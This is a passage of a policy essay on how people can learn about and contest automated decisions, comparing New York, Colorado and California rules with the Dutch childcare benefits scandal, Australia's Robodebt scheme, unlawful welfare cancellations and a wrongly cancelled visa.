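The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Because both reviews covered only employers that had published something, neither could show how many employers subject to the law had published nothing.

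The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and closer reading of the audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Its reliance on complaints weakens its claim about non-compliance, because an office that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations when almost nobody complains. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows it and that the department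 rarely did so. If the auditors are right, the city could change its approach without a new law.

Broken phone lines explain only part of why so few candidates complain. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received 2,494 complaints about other worker protections in 2025, 525 of them about protected time off, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*. An employee whose boss refuses sick leave knows that it happened and who did it. A rejected candidate who has seen no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, used no software or gave the software's score slightly too little weight for the law to apply. Candidates are therefore least able to report the worst offence under this law, using a biased tool in secret. Those who do see a notice have evidence that their employer is at least trying to comply.

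Candidates would also gain little by complaining. The city can fine the employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, but a fine does not reopen anyone's application. The law gives candidates neither the information they need to complain nor a personal reason to do so, though other things may discourage them too. Researchers and state auditors, not candidates, found the faults in how the law worked.

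### Colorado: reasons, correction and a conditional review

Colorado's legislators went further, but no one can use the new rights yet. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. When the governor signed the bill in May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records a first draft on August 11, and the office followed with an interim draft on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26.

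The Colorado law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits, though it exempts many insurers and health-care organisations that other rules already regulate. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so an employer who weighs a score and an interview equally would be covered by Colorado's law but not New York's.

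In Colorado, as in New York, people first receive a general notice. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must also write to them within 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it, and to explain their rights. On request, it must name the system and its developer, and list the types and sources of personal data used. The statute does not require the organisation to give reasons for the decision. The August draft of the rules would, and MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough.

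Kerry Thornhill explains in *Making review rights usable* that an applicant has nothing to check if she hears only that the employer considered "employment information." If she hears that the system counted four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can look for the missing months.

Marta, the electrician, could then use the right to have factual errors corrected. If a lender in Colorado had refused her, it would have to tell her how to get the duplicate loan removed from its records. It would not have to correct her score, because the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. To have the refusal itself reconsidered, she would need the separate right to "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained, look at the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". That last condition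 addresses the problem Sarra describes, of an official who always confirms the machine's result. Whether reviewers meet it will be hard to check unless they have to record what they considered, as Thornhill proposes.

A person can demand this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. Reviewing one loan decision costs a bank little, but an employer that rejected 3,000 applicants for one job could argue that reviewing even the cases of those who ask is too expensive. The phrase could therefore limit review in hiring, where New York's candidates have none.

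Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and in most cases must first give the organisation 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general's office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", as quoted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's position. The Chamber finds this too vague to rely on and wants a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

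With so little staff, Colorado will depend on complaints too. But people there are supposed to learn of the system's role with the bad result or soon after, when they have a reason to care. An applicant rejected by a large employer who gets no letter within 30 days will at least have a reason to ask.

### California: opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions that also start to apply on January 1, 2027. They cover larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, but only when they use systems that replace or nearly replace human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority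 to change the decision. A business whose recruiters meet these conditions in practice falls outside the rules, much as it would fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Where the rules apply, the business must explain the system before using it, including what kinds of data affect the output and what the alternative process is. People can later ask what the system's output about them was and how the business used it. The business must normally also let them opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

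An opt-out protects someone who distrusts the system from the start, but she has to choose before she knows whether it would treat her badly. An appeal helps people who did not think about the software until it rejected them, and they can use what they learn about its output to argue their case. Appeals are probably also cheaper for the business, because only people with a bad result have reason to appeal, and many of them won't.

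Hiring is again an exception. A business does not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant in California may therefore be able to find out what the software concluded about her, which is more than she could learn in New York, but still have no right to make anyone reconsider it. The business also makes the first judgement on whether its system meets these conditions, so an applicant who disagrees would have to pursue the matter without an internal appeal.

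In September 2026 California also enacted SB 947, a statute on automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Employees are generally better placed than applicants to spot a mistake, because they know their own work record and can compare their treatment with that of colleagues.

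## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: appeals without reasons

Unlike rejected job applicants in New York, parents in the Netherlands had the right to contest decisions about their childcare benefits. They could object, go to court if the objection failed, and then appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Many did so without ever learning what they were supposed to have done wrong, while the tax authority demanded tens of thousands of euros back from some of them.

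The benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, ran it for about 583,000 households. The monthly payments are always advances, and the office settles the final amount later (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). To keep the money, parents had to show how many hours of care they had used, what the provider had charged, and that they had paid every bill in full.

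The last condition did the most damage. The Staatscourant (2019), the government gazette, gives the example of a parent with childcare bills of €10,000 who receives €9,000 in advances and should add €1,000 herself, but pays the provider only €9,500. Until late 2019 the benefits office would have taken back the whole €9,000 because she owed the provider €500, an approach known as "all or nothing". Under the decree in the gazette, it calculates the benefit as the same 90 percent of the €9,500 she paid, so she keeps €8,550 and repays €450.

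### Two ways to come under suspicion

From 2011 the benefits office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. A special team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), looked for childcare businesses that organised fraud. If the team suspected a business, every parent who used it could lose the benefit. Separately, the office used a risk classification model from 2013 to score individual applications.

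*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, gives the fullest description of the model. The office trained the model on past applications it had judged correct or incorrect, which produced a scorecard with points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare. Each month the model gave every new application and change a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those closer to the incorrect examples. In one account, employees then checked the 100 highest-scoring cases. In another, they checked every case above 0.8 and the highest-scoring cases below it.

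A high score could delay payment, and the office usually asked the parent for documents as well. An employee, rather than the model, then made the decision. But the employee could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not have told the parent which ones they were.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The scorecard of May 2018 gave 8 points to Dutch applicants and those whose nationality was missing from the records, and -1 to those who were not Dutch. Fewer points apparently meant more risk, since the office's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though never enough by itself to produce a high score. The regulator could confirm this use of nationality from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said the practice began in 2013, but it had kept no records of the earlier training. The authority removed the indicator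 because nationality no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected.

The model did not use the second nationality of Dutch citizens. Fraud investigators also used nationality outside the model. In July 2013, for example, they ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality to look for sudden increases. The regulator found both the nationality indicator and the investigators' use of nationality discriminatory.

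### Five letters and 390 objections

The fraud team, not the model, cast suspicion on the families whose treatment first drew wide attention. These were about 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in a case that officials called CAF 11. In November 2013 tax inspectors made unannounced visits to 20 of the agency's childminders and found missing or inconsistent timesheets at many of them. They inspected the agency's books the following May. Neither inspection established that any particular parent was claiming wrongly. The office nevertheless decided on 9 July 2014 to end the benefit of all these families from 1 September, according to *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, written for the National Ombudsman (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017).

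The families then received five letters. The first, on 15 July, announced that the payments would stop but did not mention that the families could object. A week later, when many were abroad on holiday, the office invited them to bring proof of their hours, bills and payments to a tax office. The formal decision of 21 August was the first letter to mention that they could object. In October the office wrote that they had not proved payment for all the hours they had declared, and in November it formally withdrew the benefit for the whole of 2014. In many cases it also reclaimed money for 2012 or 2013.

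None of these letters identified the missing document or the month it concerned. Many parents had left the tax office with confirmation that they had handed in everything on the list. One employee noted that a couple's papers looked right and asked colleagues to phone the couple if anything was missing. The office gave none of the families a second chance to add documents. One mother kept asking which papers were missing and kept getting the general list.

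By law, the office should have first requested the documents, then sent a reminder, then suspended payment if it had a concrete suspicion, and ended the benefit only once it had established that the parent was not entitled to it. It told the Ombudsman that it had skipped the earlier steps to stop parents from "creating" evidence.

Stopping the benefit also created new grounds for refusal. Without it, most parents could not pay for childcare from September, yet staff handling the objections asked for proof that they had paid for September to December. Parents could have protected their later entitlement with a new application, but the computer system rejected applications starting on 1 September. By the office's account, the system accepted those starting on 2 September, but the office did not tell the parents this.

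The families filed 390 objections. The office had at most 18 weeks to decide each one. It missed the deadline in 160 cases, by an average of 18 months, and did not tell the parents about the delay. By November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and upheld 51 percent of them. Even parents who won could not get the benefit back for the months after 1 September 2014. A lawyer who represented about 45 of the parents reported that staff sometimes decided identical cases differently.

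A parent who had seen the investigation file might have had a better argument to offer than more bank statements. Municipal health inspectors had reported in 2012 that the agency had dealt constructively with earlier shortcomings, and in 2013 they had praised its precautions. Their reports were public, but nobody had put them in the CAF 11 file. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in 2019 that the suspicions behind the stop dated from 2011 and had been resolved by 2013. The agency did not receive the report on its own books until December 2016.

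### What the courts changed

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that one of the parents was entitled to the benefit for January to August 2014. It held that the office had ignored the rules on suspending payments and had not made clear what was wrong. The office then agreed to reconsider the objections it had rejected, but not the files of parents who had never objected. Another CAF 11 parent still had to go to the Council of State, against the state's lawyer, to get the benefit for 2013 and 2014, as members of the Tweede Kamer (2019) complained.

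These rulings concerned how the office had stopped the payments. The Council of State (Raad van State) sided with the office for years on the "all or nothing" rule itself. A Council working group later singled out the rulings of 2 April 2014 and 8 June 2016 for scrutiny. In July 2018 the Council upheld a demand for repayment from a mother of two who invoked her right to family life, in a ruling that Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik (2019) annotated.

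The court changed its position in two rulings on 23 October 2019. In one, it interpreted the childcare law as giving parents a benefit in proportion to what they had paid. In the other, annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), it required the office to weigh a parent's interests before reclaiming money. The judges explained that they had learned how severe the consequences were from the large number of cases over the years. The government applied the proportional rule in the December decree.

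Appeals therefore corrected the rule, because one court saw enough of them to recognise a pattern. But if the April 2014 ruling was a missed opportunity, the correction took more than five years, while parents kept losing under the old rule.

### What one complaint uncovered

The Ombudsman's report of August 2017 began with a complaint from the parents' lawyer in February 2016 about delays to seven objections she had filed for three clients. She added that many other families had the same problem. The Ombudsman widened the inquiry to all 232 families. He concluded that the office had stopped the payments too early and on insufficient grounds, had given inadequate reasons, and had acted far more harshly than its aim justified. He also recalled an earlier inquiry in which he had found a similarly disproportionate response to suspicion, affecting 3,745 families on a different benefit.

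The Ombudsman's four recommendations were to follow the legal order of steps, to state in every refusal exactly which information was missing, to apologise and offer the parents compensation, and to check the rejected objections against the Council of State's ruling within three months. By then the benefits office had stopped its practice of halting payments before asking questions, and had set up a special team for the objections. But it did not open an internal inquiry into CAF 11 in response to the report. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), an official advised the state secretary on the legal consequences of apologising. The following April the Ombudsman was still asking about apologies, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), a letter named after his report. The tax authority eventually apologised.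 A speaker told the Tweede Kamer in 2019 that this had taken six sets of parliamentary questions, reports from the National Ombudsman and the Children's Ombudsman, and a cancelled debate.

The Ombudsman's report does not mention the risk classification model or nationality. This is not very surprising, because these families had come under suspicion through their childminding agency. At some point, possibly after the report, the benefits office described the model to the Ombudsman in writing and assured him that a second nationality was not a reason for selection. This was true, but it left out that the model checked whether applicants were Dutch.

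### How the model came to light

In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office kept records of Dutch parents' second nationality and might be checking foreign applicants more often. A similar tip followed in July. The tax authority replied that it held no such data and did not select people by nationality. Almost two years later, in April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that the answer about the data was wrong and the answer about selection was incomplete.

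The regulator had opened the investigation on its own initiative, so it did not need a complaint from a parent. Its inspectors visited the office on 25 April 2019, questioned staff and demanded the scorecards. Answers still came slowly. According to an internal note, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019), the regulator had to turn a request from July into a formal demand with a deadline in September.

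Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, and members of parliament such as Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, were meanwhile forcing disclosure of the facts about CAF 11. On 11 May 2020 Trouw reported that the tax authority had engaged in ethnic profiling after all. The same day, the state secretaries corrected a progress report they had sent to parliament two weeks earlier, as a later letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2020) records. The regulator published its findings in July, and the finance ministry then reported that it had ended all three unlawful uses of nationality.

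### Was the model the cause?

The lesson often drawn from the scandal, that complaints revealed the harm but not its cause, is right about the model but not about the CAF 11 families. No parent could have objected to an indicator that even the employee on the case couldn't see, and the decisive evidence about the model came from tips and a regulator that could demand documents. For the CAF 11 families, one lawyer's complaint was enough for the Ombudsman to identify the immediate causes of their trouble, which were the premature stop to their benefits, the missing reasons and the long delays. He also described the rule that parents had to pay in full, but did not recommend changing it. The Council of State changed the rule after seeing a long series of individual appeals.

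The harsh law and the way officials applied it arguably did more damage than the model. The model played no part in the 232 families losing their benefit. If the check that followed had been fair, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged should have faced only a late payment and some paperwork. Some officials also treated the rule as fixed. In 2019 an internal memo advised against looking for a lenient reading of the law for CAF 11 parents, on the ground that it would affect the foundations of the benefit system.

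But the model helped determine who would face that law. A parent's expected loss is roughly the chance of a check, times the chance that the check finds a gap, times the amount reclaimed. Suppose two parents each still owe their provider €500, as in the gazette's example, and any check will find the debt. One has a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, and the other has a 3 in 100 chance because of a higher risk score. Their expected losses are €90 and €270 under "all or nothing", and €4.50 and €13.50 under the proportional rule. The change in the law cuts both losses by 95 percent, but the second parent's expected loss is still three times the first's.

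So the law probably explains most of why the damage was so large, and the model helps explain why it fell more heavily on some people than others. The scorecards do not show how many families lost their benefit after a high score, so they are not enough to determine how much of the damage began with the model.

### Compensation

By the end of 2025 the state had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, the government reported that about 60 percent of them had received exactly that amount and that the average was about €40,400. It had paid out more than €1.7 billion.

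Parents who lost more can claim further damages, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The government wants to make them all an offer by the end of 2027. A foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents can get an offer within a month through an online portal, but four in five choose the foundation, which takes about three months but lets them tell their story.

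The flat minimum spared victims from proving each loss, but it also led to mistaken payments. The news site NL Times (2026), in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated*, cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources estimate that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support. The state's liability may still grow, since a court in The Hague published a ruling on 25 November that the state is liable for harm to one parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

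### The algorithm register and access to files

In December 2022 the government opened a national algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use and why they use them. Publication was voluntary at first. A frank entry for the risk classification model in 2016 could have led a journalist or a member of parliament to ask about nationality years earlier, but it would not have told a parent whether the model had selected her application. It would also have depended on the honesty of the organisation that gave the data protection authority a wrong answer in 2017, so a register needs someone who can check the entries. Since 2023 a department of the data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms, though each regulator remains responsible for its own field.

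Dutch administrative law already gave people who objected to a decision the right to see the documents in their case. But parents who asked for their files in 2019 received copies in which officials had blacked out page after page. The organisation that pays the compensation now compiles a personal file for parents who request one. That can help them claim damages, but they needed the documents when they were writing their objections.

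## Robodebt and later Australian errors: appeals won while the system ran on

The Dutch benefits rule changed after the country's highest administrative court had seen enough cases to recognise a pattern. Australian welfare recipients began winning cases against a faulty calculation about a year after the government introduced it. But the tribunal ruled in private, and the government kept using the calculation until late 2019.

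The scheme now known as Robodebt started in mid-2015 to find people who had been overpaid benefits, and the government expected it to save billions of dollars. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the earnings recipients had reported with the tax office's records. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain the difference, DHS estimated an overpayment and sent a bill. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

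### A year's income divided by 26

Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight falls as their earnings rise. The tax office's figures covered a whole year, so DHS used income averaging, dividing the annual figure by 26 and treating the result as what the person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a warehouse worker named Daniel earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. He then loses his job and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight until the end of June. He truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

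The tax office's total for Daniel is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which he had no work. Earnings of $1,000 would have reduced his benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450. DHS therefore bills him for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although he owes nothing.

The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. If Daniel had secretly earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, the tax office's total would also have been $26,000, and the debt would have been real. The annual total therefore could not show whether he had reported his earnings honestly. It could justify asking him about them, but DHS also used it to decide what he had earned each fortnight. Daniel's case is not unusual, since many people claim unemployment benefit because their earnings stopped partway through the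 year.

### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

Daniel could clear himself with payslips, but these were hard to produce for work he had done years before. He could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a long-standing critic of the scheme who was the responsible minister when he spoke, told parliament that AAT members had made a series of decisions from 2016 questioning the legal basis for averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made several such rulings in 2017. He reasoned that DHS had to establish that a debt existed, and that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

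The tribunal heard welfare cases in two tiers. It did not publish its first-tier decisions, and each one applied only to the case it decided. An appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public. People who had just won had no reason to appeal, so only the government could bring one, and it never appealed Carney's decisions or similar later ones. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later official inquiry, which found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, was likewise "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have come if people had known what the tribunal was deciding and how often.

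Those findings describe the effect of not appealing, but the motive is harder to establish. Officials may have wanted to protect the scheme, or senior officials may not have read the rulings. The manager of the DHS appeals branch, a Ms Bundy, testified in January 2023 that she had not read a key tribunal decision about the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is a weak excuse, since it works out to about 33 decisions per person per year. She also had not read legal advice from 2014, the year before the scheme began, that averaging would not be lawful. But negligence cannot be the whole explanation, because officials who rejected the tribunal's reasoning must have known what it was.

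The secrecy also affected people who had not yet appealed. Daniel could see from his bill how much he owed, but he could not find out that tribunal members had already thrown out debts calculated in the same way. He or an adviser would have had to work out the legal argument themselves, and if he assumed that the government had calculated the debt correctly, he would probably have paid.

### The Ombudsman, a test case and the Royal Commission

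Complaints about the bills multiplied in the Australian summer of 2016–17, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal agencies, opened an investigation on its own initiative. In an April 2017 report, it criticised DHS for poor planning and unclear letters, and recommended better communication and more help for people who struggled with the online process. It did not determine whether averaging was lawful. It accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information DHS had, but Daniel's $5,850 bill was accurate in that sense too. The recommendations made debts easier to dispute but did not stop the averaging.

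Robodebt reached the Federal Court in 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, supported two women who sued. DHS withdrew the first woman's debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the court declared in November 2019, with the government's agreement, that averaged income could not by itself show that she owed anything. Days earlier the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised refunds, which meant reopening hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

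Amato's argument was essentially the one Carney had accepted more than two years before. But a public declaration by a federal court applied in practice to every averaged debt, so the government could no longer lose the argument privately and keep the system running. It had nearly done so again in the first case.

In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). One part of the report covers the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including the departments' lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy. Holmes also referred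 the conduct of several people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated it for serious corruption. The referred matters included events surrounding the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

Several recommendations aimed to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. Two others concerned automated decisions in general. One asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, people would have a clear path to a review, departmental websites would explain in plain language how the automation works, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The other asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Together they would combine the rights to know about and contest a decision with a regulator that looks for errors without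 waiting for someone to object.

### A law that changed and software that did not

Income averaging was unlawful from the start. The next large error came from automation that was lawful until parliament changed a word in the statute.

Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set penalties for Australian job seekers on income support who don't complete required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private companies known as employment service providers set most of the tasks and can record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and a second costs two. After a third, the agency cancels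 the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

Before April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure had to cancel the payment. An amendment then changed "must" cancel to "may" cancel, and the official also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the failure. The government's example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

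The software cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, with no step for considering whether to cancel it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that the officials did not consider this themselves either, so the cancellations were unlawful. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 985 cancellations affected 964 people.

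The error arose from assumptions within the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework. Its policy team thought the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice, and assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers had never intended the new wording to support automated decisions, and assumed that the policy team understood it. Services Australia noticed the problem in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft. It asked what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting on its questions "critically important". Four days later, after the two agencies had met, DEWR wrote that the bill was not meant to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

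The quality checks could not catch the error because they rested on the same assumption. DEWR tested whether new versions of the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that anyone tested the rules against the law. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed the law supported automatic cancellation, so they could have checked all 985 files and passed every one.

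An individual appeal was also unlikely to expose the error. The agency's standard letter gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason for the cancellation, so someone who disagreed would probably argue about the excuse, perhaps with a medical certificate. To find the error, she would have had to know that the law had changed and that the official should have considered a second question but had not. The reason she was given would have been accurate but incomplete, which makes this a harder case for the right to know than a letter with no reasons at all.

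In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the problem. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, and did not announce the pause publicly at the time. Its staff briefed the Ombudsman in late November, and the head of the department wrote to him a week later. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy group, raised similar concerns with him two days after that.

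The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR might not have needed to act on the first warning. But by March it knew enough to act, and in his view it chose to leave job seekers with the risk of an unlawful decision instead of bearing the risk itself. A pause that later proved unnecessary would have done little harm, since very few people reached the third penalty, while a wrong cancellation took four weeks' income from someone living below the poverty line.

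The pause did not cover a separate provision for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to, and a further 45 people then lost their payments automatically under it. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman later noted concerns that this provision had affected many more people, and cited a newspaper analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations at over 300,000.

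The software also contained ordinary bugs. Two of them, one present since the framework began in 2018, kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. DEWR identified the first in April 2020 but did not release fixes for the two until August and September 2023. Those fixes caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The department found two more errors in 2024. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

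### What job seekers learned and how they could object

The second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, covers what happened before and after a cancellation. Officials explained penalties by telephone, then sent a template letter that did not explain why they had rejected the person's excuse. The invitation to call for an explanation and the information about review were in small print. The letter described itself as notice of a decision "under social security law", which meant that the recipient could challenge the decision before the tribunal, but few people without legal training would guess this. In one of four recorded interviews the investigators examined, the official never mentioned the right to a review.

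Job seekers also had trouble finding out which decisions they could contest. DEWR told the Ombudsman that a job seeker's plan explains how to have providers' decisions reviewed if they affect payments, but other official information suggested that many such decisions could not be appealed. Services Australia does not review demerits and sends people back to the provider or to DEWR. People also cannot appeal Services Australia's assessment that they are capable of meeting the requirements, although that assessment puts them in the Penalty Zone. By the time job seekers could appeal a cancellation to a tribunal, many of the decisions that led to it could not be reviewed.

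Those earlier decisions were often wrong. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 percent of them after talking to the job seeker. The most common grounds were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up on the wrong day. In three months of 2024, the agency found that 51 percent of the people it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In most of these cases, it had learned something new from the person.

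These routine checks probably corrected far more mistakes than appeals alone would have, but they depended heavily on how well people could speak for themselves. The Ombudsman found that providers' records often contained little about a job seeker's circumstances, so an official might learn of an illness or homelessness only if the person volunteered it over the phone. Most job seekers had five business days to respond to a reported failure before their payments stopped, but people in the Penalty Zone lost their payments immediately and had to argue their case without an income.

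DEWR could not tell the investigators how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, or how complaints about providers had ended, because it had not kept this information in a usable form. Between July 2022 and July 2024 people lodged 11,652 complaints, 94 percent of them about providers. The department needed to connect complaints with their outcomes to find a provider or rule that kept producing the same mistake. It has recorded outcomes since March 2025.

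### Compensation for an unlawful decision

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations without waiting for anyone to object. This was better than the practice of the Dutch benefits office, which would not reopen the files of parents who had never objected. But the department compensated only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the new discretion properly. It found enough in its records to recommend compensation for 603 people and invited another 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of them succeeded. A second review of the records added 11 more, for a total of 651 people and $936,124.80, an average of about $1,440 each.

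The department had an argument for this approach because its compensation scheme requires it to consider the loss in each case. A person whose payment a careful official would also have cancelled arguably lost nothing through the error. The Ombudsman replied that all 964 people had suffered an unlawful cancellation, regardless of what an official would have decided, and that the agencies should not make them search for evidence after the agencies' own mistake and a delay of up to three years. In effect, the two disagreed about who should bear the uncertainty when nobody can tell what an official would have decided.

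The Ombudsman's argument is stronger, partly because the department made the evidence so hard to provide. The department's first letter did not tell people when or why the cancellation had happened. Of those affected, 46 percent were First Nations people, compared with 16 percent of the providers' clients, and 24 percent had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The low response probably reflects these obstacles more than a lack of valid claims. Paying the remaining 313 people the average amount would have cost about $450,000.

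Even people who succeeded received a final letter that left out the amount, which Services Australia sent separately. They had to make another claim for further losses, such as interest on money they had borrowed for rent. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts all the recommendations addressed to the department, including one to help people describe their losses before it decides on compensation.

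### Mr D: one complaint about one visa

In September 2025, between the two reports on job seekers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *What if the computer is wrong?*, an investigation that began with a single complaint. The complainant, whom the report calls Mr D, lived in Australia with his wife and two children and had applied for protection. The Department of Home Affairs refused his application, so he appealed to the AAT. While he waited, he held a bridging visa, a temporary visa that lets someone stay lawfully until their main application is decided. His also allowed him to work.

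The tribunal split the family's appeal between two of its divisions. The first set aside the refusal of Mr D's application and told the department to consider it again. Three months later, the second division sent his wife's application back as well, and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the first had already dealt with it.

Mr D had won his appeal, but a member of the department's staff recorded the second decision as a finding of no jurisdiction, without the reason. Under the migration rules, a bridging visa ends if the holder's appeal was not properly made. In October 2023 the system treated the entry as showing that Mr D's appeal was not properly made, and automatically cancelled his visa.

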